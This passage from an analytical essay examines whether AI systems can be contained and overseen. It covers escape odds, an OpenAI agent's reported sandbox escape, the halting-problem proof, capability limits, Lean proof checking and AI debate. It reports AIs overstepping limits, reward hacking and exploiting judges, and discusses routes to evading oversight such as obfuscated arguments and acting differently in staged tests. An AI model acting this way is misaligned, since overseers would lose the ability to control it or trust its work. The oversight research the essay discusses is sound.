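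### The first move and the word "eventually"

People have a large advantage in designing containment because they choose the system's hardware, training data and surroundings before it exists. They can also run copies of it under different conditions, pause it and erase its memory, which no guard can do to a human prisoner. But they have to fix every flaw within the system's reach, because it could escape by finding just one.

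Containment depends heavily on whether overseers notice failed escape attempts. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If nobody notices the failures and the system keeps trying, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent, and it approaches certainty as the attempts continue.

Now suppose the overseers notice half of the failed attempts and shut the system down when they do. On any attempt, the chance of escape is 0.001 and the chance of shutdown is 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.4995. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that the system ever escapes is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.4995), or about 0.2 percent, so eventual escape is no longer guaranteed.

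A wider capability gap changes both numbers. If each attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time and the overseers notice only 5 percent of the failures, the system escapes in about 83 percent of cases. Repetition can also restore the original conclusion. If each system had a 0.2 percent chance of escaping before it was caught, and developers ran 500 of them in turn without learning from earlier attempts, the chance of at least one escape would again be 63 percent.

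How people respond to a near miss therefore matters as much as the barrier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment for running AI systems. OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this significantly set it back against competitors. The escape supports the premise that containment built by people has flaws, but the pause shows that a developer can respond to a warning, at least when the escaped system is too weak to prevent the response.

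### Whether its aims must conflict with people's

The argument depends on a conflict of aims, since a system that shared its overseers' aims would have no reason to escape against their wishes. The conflict need not involve hatred or a wish for freedom. In the Hugging Face break-in, restrictions stood between the OpenAI model and its assigned task. A system that puts finishing a task ahead of the limits on how it may do so already has an aim that conflicts with its overseers' aims.

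MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives AI systems strange motives that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence acting on such motives would wipe out humanity. Carlsmith (2025) disputes that strange motives must lead to disaster in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. People could then shape its motives to some extent, limit its options, and use its work to make the next generation of AI safer.

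Carlsmith's reply lowers the standard for alignment, since people would need the system to behave well reliably in certain situations, not to share all their values. But those situations include the first one in which the system could escape and get away with it. Overseers cannot safely test this with a real opportunity to escape, and a system that recognises a staged one may behave differently when the opportunity is real. The premise that the system's aims will conflict with people's is probably true in the mild form that the Hugging Face incident illustrates. MIRI's stronger form remains a prediction about training methods, and a breakthrough in alignment could make it false.

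### Safe but useless

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to sceptics who used to say that nobody would be foolish enough to give a dangerous AI much freedom. They agree that an AI is easy to contain if people want nothing from it. Engineers could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because it could not cure cancer or invent anything.

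In one thought experiment, an AI may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom people hope to obtain marvellous new technology. No human could have designed this technology, so to build it Alice has to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand. In effect, the AI can now act in the physical world through her. It does not need to trick her into letting it out, because her job is to follow its instructions.

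People can ease the dilemma by limiting how much of the system's output they act on. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Ten such answers can select among at most 1,024 plans. If people have written all the plans themselves and would accept any of them, the worst a hostile system can do is choose the least good one. A hospital could safely ask in this way which of two approved drugs to try first. Such advice would be useful, but not useful enough to justify spending billions of dollars on a superintelligence.

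People can also sometimes check an answer they could not have found, which makes more tasks safe to hand over. The dilemma is therefore a trade-off that varies by task. It is hardest to avoid with inventions that nobody can describe in advance or fully understand afterwards, which are also where people most want help.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the debate has become quaint, because developers hardly try to confine their systems. They train AIs on computers connected to the internet, let them run code and give them access to users' email, because a system that can do more makes more money. Like Vinge, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a company that held back to lose out to a more reckless one. This part of the argument depends on developers' choices, which laws or agreements could change, but the trade-off between safety and usefulness would remain.

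### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that the fear of superintelligence confuses capability, roughly how well a system performs tasks, with power, roughly how far it can change the world around it (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they object to treating AI as a separate species and compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent agents. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

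A chess program can beat every human player but cannot stop its owner from closing the laptop, while a president of ordinary intelligence can command an army. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence. People today can do far more than people 20,000 years ago, whose brains were much the same. On this view, AI is another such tool, so a rogue system should be compared with people who also have AI.

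If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, the capability argument has a gap, because a system that can outthink its overseers may lack the means to act on its plans. The paper's remedies aim to deny it those means. A summary of the paper lists auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has a certain property. It also lists circuit breakers, which halt a system when its activity passes a set limit, and "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its task requires. For example, a hospital would withhold the password to patient records from an agent that doesn't need them.

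Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) and are expanding it into a book for 2027. They stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explained why they see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research and progress becomes very fast.

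*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to their central inference. They observe that technologies change society gradually, conclude that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and infer that people can control it as they controlled earlier ones. The objection has force because a developer can run its strongest system in its own data centre on the day training ends. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt AI, but that delay does nothing to contain the developer's system.

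Capability can also turn into power. A system that writes excellent software earns money for whoever runs it, so they have a reason to give it more access. Yudkowsky and Soares describe developers doing this. People can keep a system's intelligence from becoming power, but there is no guarantee that they will. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against the belief that developers already apply controls such as least privilege well, and weaker evidence against the controls themselves.

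Both sides also use analogies in which a modest difference in intelligence decides who is in charge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now survive only if humans let them. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks and now hopes to build AI that cares for people as a mother does, has compared future AI to an adult who can bribe a three-year-old with sweets.

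The comparisons with gorillas and three-year-olds illustrate how badly the weaker party fares once it has no means of control left, but they leave out the period in which people still control the AI. Gorillas did not design human beings and could not read their plans, test many versions of them or switch them off. A three-year-old did not choose the adult's character and cannot take legal action against the adult.

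Sceptics can point to voters, who govern countries full of experts, and to shareholders, who dismiss managers whose jobs they could not do. Neither group needs to match the ability of the people it supervises. Voters judge by results and hear from rival experts. Shareholders hire auditors, and courts enforce their rights. Even with these checks, managers at the American energy company Enron hid huge losses from shareholders for years before it collapsed in 2001.

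Voters and shareholders also benefit from a small capability gap. An auditor is about as clever as the manager and has different interests, and the manager cannot copy the auditor at will. Shareholders' experience would be much less reassuring if the only auditor able to follow an AI's work were another AI of the same design. Supervisors must also be able to dismiss the system safely, which a hospital could not do if it could no longer run its network without the agent. The comparison therefore supports keeping rival advisers and the ability to do without the system, and it weakens as people give these up.

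### A proof that no program can screen every program for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to replace such comparisons with mathematics. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a computer program will eventually finish, or "halt", or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine this correctly for every program and every input.

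He proved this by contradiction. Suppose a perfect halting-checker existed. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. If it would halt, the contrary program runs forever, and if it would not, the contrary program halts. Given its own text, the contrary program therefore halts exactly when it does not halt. That is impossible, so no perfect halting-checker exists.

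Now suppose someone has a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D). It always finishes, and it correctly reports whether program R, given input D, will harm humans. The proof turns it into a halting-checker:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs sealed off from the world, so running it harms nobody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to a second routine, HarmHumans, which is certain to hurt people in a finite time.
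3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I, because otherwise it never reaches the second routine.
4. Apply the harm-checker to HaltHarm. A "yes" means that T halts, and a "no" means that T runs forever.
5. The harm-checker has now solved the halting problem for every T and I. Turing showed that nothing can do so, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

For example, suppose T searches for positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, such that x<sup>n</sup> + y<sup>n</sup> = z<sup>n</sup>, and halts if it finds any. HaltHarm is then harmless only because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The harm-checker would have to answer this question and every other one that a program can express as a search.

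Containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, is impossible because it requires a perfect harm-checker, which cannot exist. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that the machine can run any program, that its inputs can be arbitrarily complex and that it has at least one way of harming people. They add that, by a related result called Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether another program is superintelligent, so people might not know when they had built a superintelligence.

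### What the proof leaves open

The definition requires the gate to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Turing's result still permits a gate that can answer "don't know" and treats that answer as a refusal. Such a gate could approve only programs that somebody has proved harmless. It would let no harm through, but it would reject many useful programs, including the Fermat example before anyone had proved Fermat's theorem. Turing's result resembles the usefulness dilemma in that it rules out a gate that is both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive.

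A problem that is unsolvable in general can still be solvable in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", very simple machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. No program can identify them all. When the paper appeared in 2021, about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases in 2024 and confirmed that the longest-running machine that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps. The example shows that people can prove things about individual machines even where no general method exists, but it gives no assurance about a superintelligence, which would be vastly more complicated than a five-state machine.

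The theorem applies even to one particular AI if that AI can run any program, because its inputs can then include any program. To avoid this, people would have to restrict what the AI receives, how long it runs or what it may do. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of software, such as programs that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from working on the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change.

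One answer is to formally verify the program that relays the AI's answers, rather than the AI itself. A small program that passes on only the words "yes" and "no" is simple enough for a complete proof, whatever is running behind it. Overseers could not tell from that proof whether a "yes" was good advice.

Real computers also have limited memory, so in principle a checker could follow one until it halted or returned to an earlier state. This is little help in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

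Evidence can also justify confidence without a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks might bring the error rate as low as people like, though never to zero. The correction argument for reason requires the remaining errors to be small enough to survive, and the theorem does not rule that out. But an error rate describes a particular collection of cases, so a low rate is less reassuring when a system is searching for the errors. A checker that is wrong about one in a billion programs drawn at random may still be wrong about the one a hostile system has searched for.

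The same theorem applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people open apps every day without harm. They doubt that this practical safety carries over to a superintelligence, and they may be right. But their doubt is based on the system's ability to adapt, not on the theorem, which applies equally to a calendar app and a superintelligence. The proof rules out a perfect general screen, but it adds little to the case that a particular system will escape, which still depends on the premises about ability and aims.

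### Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible

Yampolskiy's claims go further than the theorem. In 2012 he wrote that people should never let an AI out of its box. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he argued that people cannot fully control any superintelligence, boxed or not, and that those who build one should have to prove otherwise.

Yampolskiy distinguishes several kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, the car does not wait for an order and decides for itself what is best for the passenger. Yampolskiy argues that safety and human control conflict, because a car under explicit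 control obeys even dangerous orders, while a car under fully delegated control takes over the decisions.

He also argues that no machine can follow every possible command, because a machine ordered to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This is correct but proves little, since a hospital does not lose control of its agent just because the agent cannot carry out a contradictory order.

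The example of the car is more instructive because it describes a real choice about how much judgement to hand over, but it does not show that every option is unacceptable. A car that stops at the first safe place and lets the passenger overrule it provides a good deal of both safety and control. Yampolskiy's demand for proof raises a separate question about who should bear the risk while it remains unsettled whether a superintelligence can be controlled. Developers have not shown that they can control one, and it is reasonable to expect them to show this first, even without a proof that control is impossible.

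### OpenAI's proposal to limit the capability gap

A developer could also avoid the capability argument by keeping its first premise false. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed roughly this on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that there are reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

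The proposal has two principles. The first limits how far superintelligence may exceed people, though the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second sets capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer should have to stop unless it has demonstrated that the required safeguards are in place and sufficient.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's claim that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their argument therefore does not depend on AI having aims that conflict with people's. Wiener's objection to the off switch would apply even to a well-meaning system, since people could not tell what needed correcting.

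OpenAI favours perplexity for measuring the gap, and uses it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is the typical probability per word. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. The logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, is two bits per word here, which is also how much space the text would take up if it were compressed using the model's predictions.

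Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's scores to encourage other developers to agree on common limits. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

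The main drawback is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach it to solve problems and write code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit on perplexity would hardly have slowed OpenAI during those years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

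Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this loophole for models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52 percent as fast as frontier scores, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, and cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models. Such a cap can slow the growth of the capability gap but cannot stop it.

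Scores are also hard to compare between companies because models split text into pieces differently. If two models can each compress a passage into 200 bits, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 80, the first uses 2 bits per piece and the second 2.5. Their perplexities are 4 and about 5.7, though they predict the passage equally well. Converting the scores to bits per character removes this difference, but not differences from testing the models on different texts.

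Perplexity also lacks a human reference point, which a limit "relative to people" would seem to need. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predicted text better than people. Those models did not threaten anyone's control. Somebody would have to decide on other grounds which score corresponds to a dangerous lead over people.

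OpenAI has not said what that score is. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen if one did not. It states only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Faisal adds that the proposal contains no timetable and no role for government, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic published detailed proposals for legislation on the same day.

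Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if the developer judges its own evidence, but too harsh if the developer can loosen a limit only by showing evidence to someone who is free to reject it. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind, but outsiders cannot repeat the tests behind its published scores, which were done on its internal code. A company that cannot check its rivals' scores has the same reason to doubt their restraint as a government that cannot verify another government's slowdown.

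## Checking the work of a better thinker

A wide capability gap is less dangerous where overseers can check work they could not have done themselves. The better-reasoner argument assumes that a capable enough system can produce reasons its overseers cannot rebut. But overseers can sometimes test the system's conclusion directly instead of rebutting its reasons, and testing a conclusion is often much easier than reaching it.

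### Finding and checking

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. No published method would let an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen 600-digit number within a human lifetime, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in a fraction of a second.

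The factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that lets a person confirm an answer with little work. Multiplying the factors gives the same result whoever suggested them, so an overseer can check the answer without knowing the system's goals. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these questions are far harder to answer than to check, though nobody has proved it.

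Many claims have no short proof that a person can check. The hospital's agent can show that a file is corrupted by pointing to the damaged line, but it can't point to any one line to show that none of a million files is corrupted. Similarly, a chess program can't prove that White can force a win within 50 moves by showing one winning game, because Black might have played differently. A full list of White's answers to every possible reply would be too long for anyone to read.

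### What a proof checker does

A mathematical proof can certify a claim about infinitely many cases, but long proofs are hard for people to check. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, several mathematicians began reviewing it intensively. Two months later, one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed a year to close it, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

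Computers can take over this kind of checking if someone writes the proof in enough detail. The mathematician Thomas Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's programming language. A program called the kernel then checks the proof, accepting a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of the author's eloquence or reputation.

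Until recently, few people had the time to write so much detail. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 work-years. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and more than 29,000 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually checked each other's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones this way.

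Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to do the same job. He told The Next Web, in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that the result reveals nothing about mathematics, since mathematicians had long accepted Wiles's proof. The result is more informative about oversight, because people can rely on the proof without reading its 13 million lines.

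The company Axiom Math then formalized a much longer human proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that people can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

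The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how they reached the theorem by another route. Expert readers had missed the flaw even though people of similar ability wrote the proof. With a proof checker, people can now check a machine's mathematics more reliably than they used to check each other's.

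### What a person still has to trust

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He states in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> is never equal to c<sup>n</sup>. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

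A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous than a false statement, because its proof will pass, whereas nobody can prove the false one. Buzzard looked at 290 results from a large collection of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 with Lean code attached. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code stated every paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

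A program confirmed that the agents' statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works. This is reasonable, since a mistake in the definition of one of the listed groups would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false.

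People also have to trust the kernel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July a false proof, made with AI assistance, passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of a second checker because each had a different bug. His team published a fix within an hour of the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels, so that users could check a proof with several different programs. Claude had written one of them, under heavy human supervision, and had proved it consistent. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the software that turns the kernel into a running program could still contain mistakes.

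In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results checked in Lean but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. He is right that most people will never follow the proof, but they rely on a checker that others can inspect and rerun, which is safer than trusting whoever wrote the proof. Rerunning it can be hard in practice. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him access to a far larger machine. An overseer who has to borrow equipment from the company under review is not fully independent.

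A checked proof may also differ from the explanation that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The formal proof, written in Lean, does not follow the written argument, so it does not confirm that argument. An overseer should therefore not assume that a system's plain-language explanation has been checked just because a formal proof comes with it.

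The same care is needed outside mathematics. The hospital could ask its agent for a formal proof that a repair never changes a patient's record. Checking the proof would be easy, but someone would still have to define "changes a patient's record" to cover every case the hospital cares about, including deleting the only key to an encrypted file.

### Letting two systems argue

Debate is a way to help a human judge assess answers that have no short proof to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems to win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

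Suppose the hospital wants to know how many times its agent opened patient records. The answer is spread over eight long logs, and the judge has time to read only one. Debater A says 21, which is correct, and debater B says 20. The judge asks both to split their totals between the first four logs and the last four, and then to keep splitting whichever half they disagree about.

| Logs in dispute | A's split | B's split |
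|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 10 in logs 1–4, 11 in logs 5–8 | 10 in logs 1–4, 10 in logs 5–8 |
| 5 to 8 | 5 in logs 5–6, 6 in logs 7–8 | 5 in logs 5–6, 5 in logs 7–8 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 in log 7, 6 in log 8 | 0 in log 7, 5 in log 8 |

The judge opens log 8, counts six entries and rules for A. B could have chosen a different log for the missing entry, but had to put it in one of them because B's figures have to add up to 20. The judge would need ten splits for 1,024 logs and 20 splits for about a million, and would still read only one log.

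Debate can also settle the chess question. One debater plays White and the other plays Black. If White can force a win, a perfect White player will win whatever Black does, and the judge only has to know the rules and follow one game. Irving and colleagues generalised this idea. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can answer any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps enormous time. A judge who examines an answer without a debate can settle only the questions in NP.

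In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only a few pixels. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two debaters competed to convince it.

The log debate worked because A knew the correct total for every group of logs, but real debaters do not play perfectly. Suppose B presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot tell which step is false. If A has to challenge one step, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If it picks any other, the judge examines a sound step and B appears honest. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is a serious difficulty for oversight because both the judge and the honest system may be unable to find the flaw.

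Theorists have partial answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, is meant to address obfuscated arguments. Both are mathematical results about idealised debaters, so experiments are needed to test how well real judges do.

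### How judges have done

The early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and the judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered alone. Some of debate's earlier success probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge lacked, which is useful but does not show that a judge can evaluate reasoning beyond its own.

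*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) examines the capability gap directly, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead makes the stronger player about a 10 to 1 favourite. In its chain of supervision, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. With a total gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, a game about hidden identities, 10.0 percent in a task about planted flaws in code, and 9.4 percent in a war game. All four rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. These figures come from curves fitted to games, so they are weak evidence of the success rate in a real company. But they suggest that debate holds up better than the alternatives, though it still fails about half the time at that gap.

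A judge can sometimes assess the work of a much more capable model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

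The difference in problem-solving ability did not explain which pairings benefited from debate. In one successful pairing, the stronger model solved 62.5 percent of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5 percent. In one that failed, the figures were 67.7 and 59.0 percent. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Its main effect was to stop judges from approving wrong solutions. One independent criticism was about as useful as a full exchange with rebuttals. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a judge.

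Very weak judges may need a method other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two systems worked through their disagreement step by step and the judge examined the result. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better this way than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 percent worse. These figures come from one pair of debating models. Two systems that cooperate could also agree on the same mistake, a worry that debate avoids.

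Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with people, using 507 participants and ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. They chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Participants picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single consultant replaced the debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, not a significant change. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion among participants afterwards did not improve it further.

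Debate therefore corrected many false beliefs, but single judges did only a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Confident verdicts were more reliable. Among people who read a debate, those at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time, though they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts. Among weaker AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. A company that replaces its human judges with cheap models could lose the benefit of debate.

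None of these debaters had practised against the people or models judging them, so developers who use debate in training may get different results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure) in models trained through debates before an AI judge. But in another 2026 experiment, which Carro and colleagues cite, debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses even as their accuracy in mathematics improved.

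### Questions that end in a judgement

The log debate ended with a fact that the judge could look up, but a debate about values may not. Suppose the hospital's agent recommends closing a rural clinic and treating its patients in the city. Debaters can establish how much longer the journeys would be and how many more patients would survive surgery. Even if they agree on every figure, somebody must still decide how many long journeys are worth accepting to save one life. A debater can also mislead the judge at this point without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention.

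Long-run effects are also hard to check because existing documents can't settle claims about them. For example, the agent might say that staff will still be able to run the network without it in 15 years. Debaters can divide that forecast into smaller ones about hiring, training and software, but those are still forecasts. Elasky and colleagues worked only with tasks that a program could mark, and they regard success in fields where answers are harder to check as a hypothesis.

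Proof checkers do not help much here either, since someone would have to define "good for patients" in a formal language. An overseer can still insist on evidence for the parts of a proposal that can be checked. This leaves less room for deception, but the overseer still has to judge the rest, which may be most of the proposal for the most important decisions.

### More work than anyone can check

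Even easy checks take time, and AI systems can produce work far faster than people can review it. According to Proofs and Prompts, the OpenAI collection contained 722 papers, which took the company's models an average of three hours each. If an expert needed a week to check each paper, the whole collection would take about 14 years. The models' total working time was 90 days, and many copies can work at once. Three papers that came without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

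A journal or conference that receives too many papers could require each one to come with a public video in which an author explains the argument. Preparing the video would take time, and failing to explain a paper in public would be embarrassing, so people would have less reason to submit results they don't understand. Reviewers would still have to check whether the paper is right, since an author can understand an argument and overlook its flaw. The rule would also depend on having a human author whose reputation is at stake, and the thousands of repairs that an AI agent might send a hospital have no such author.

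Computers can take on more of the checking, but they have limits too. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, which current methods of checking with independent kernels cannot handle. He treats this as an engineering problem, and it may well be one. Human attention is harder to expand, and hurried reviewers are likely to miss more.

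Overseers can instead check a random sample, but this works better for common faults than for rare ones. If one of 10,000 repairs is dangerous and the hospital examines a tenth of them, it has a 90 percent chance of missing the dangerous one. It could avoid this by using only the repairs its staff have examined, but some sound repairs would then have to wait.

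## Whether an overseer can be argued out of a decision

A hospital that blocks every repair its staff have not examined will often refuse its agent's requests, including sound ones. The agent can then argue for them, and it may argue better than the person who has to answer. Nobody has observed a superintelligence doing this, so the evidence comes from a few role-plays between people and many experiments in which current AI systems tried to persuade people.

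### The AI-box games

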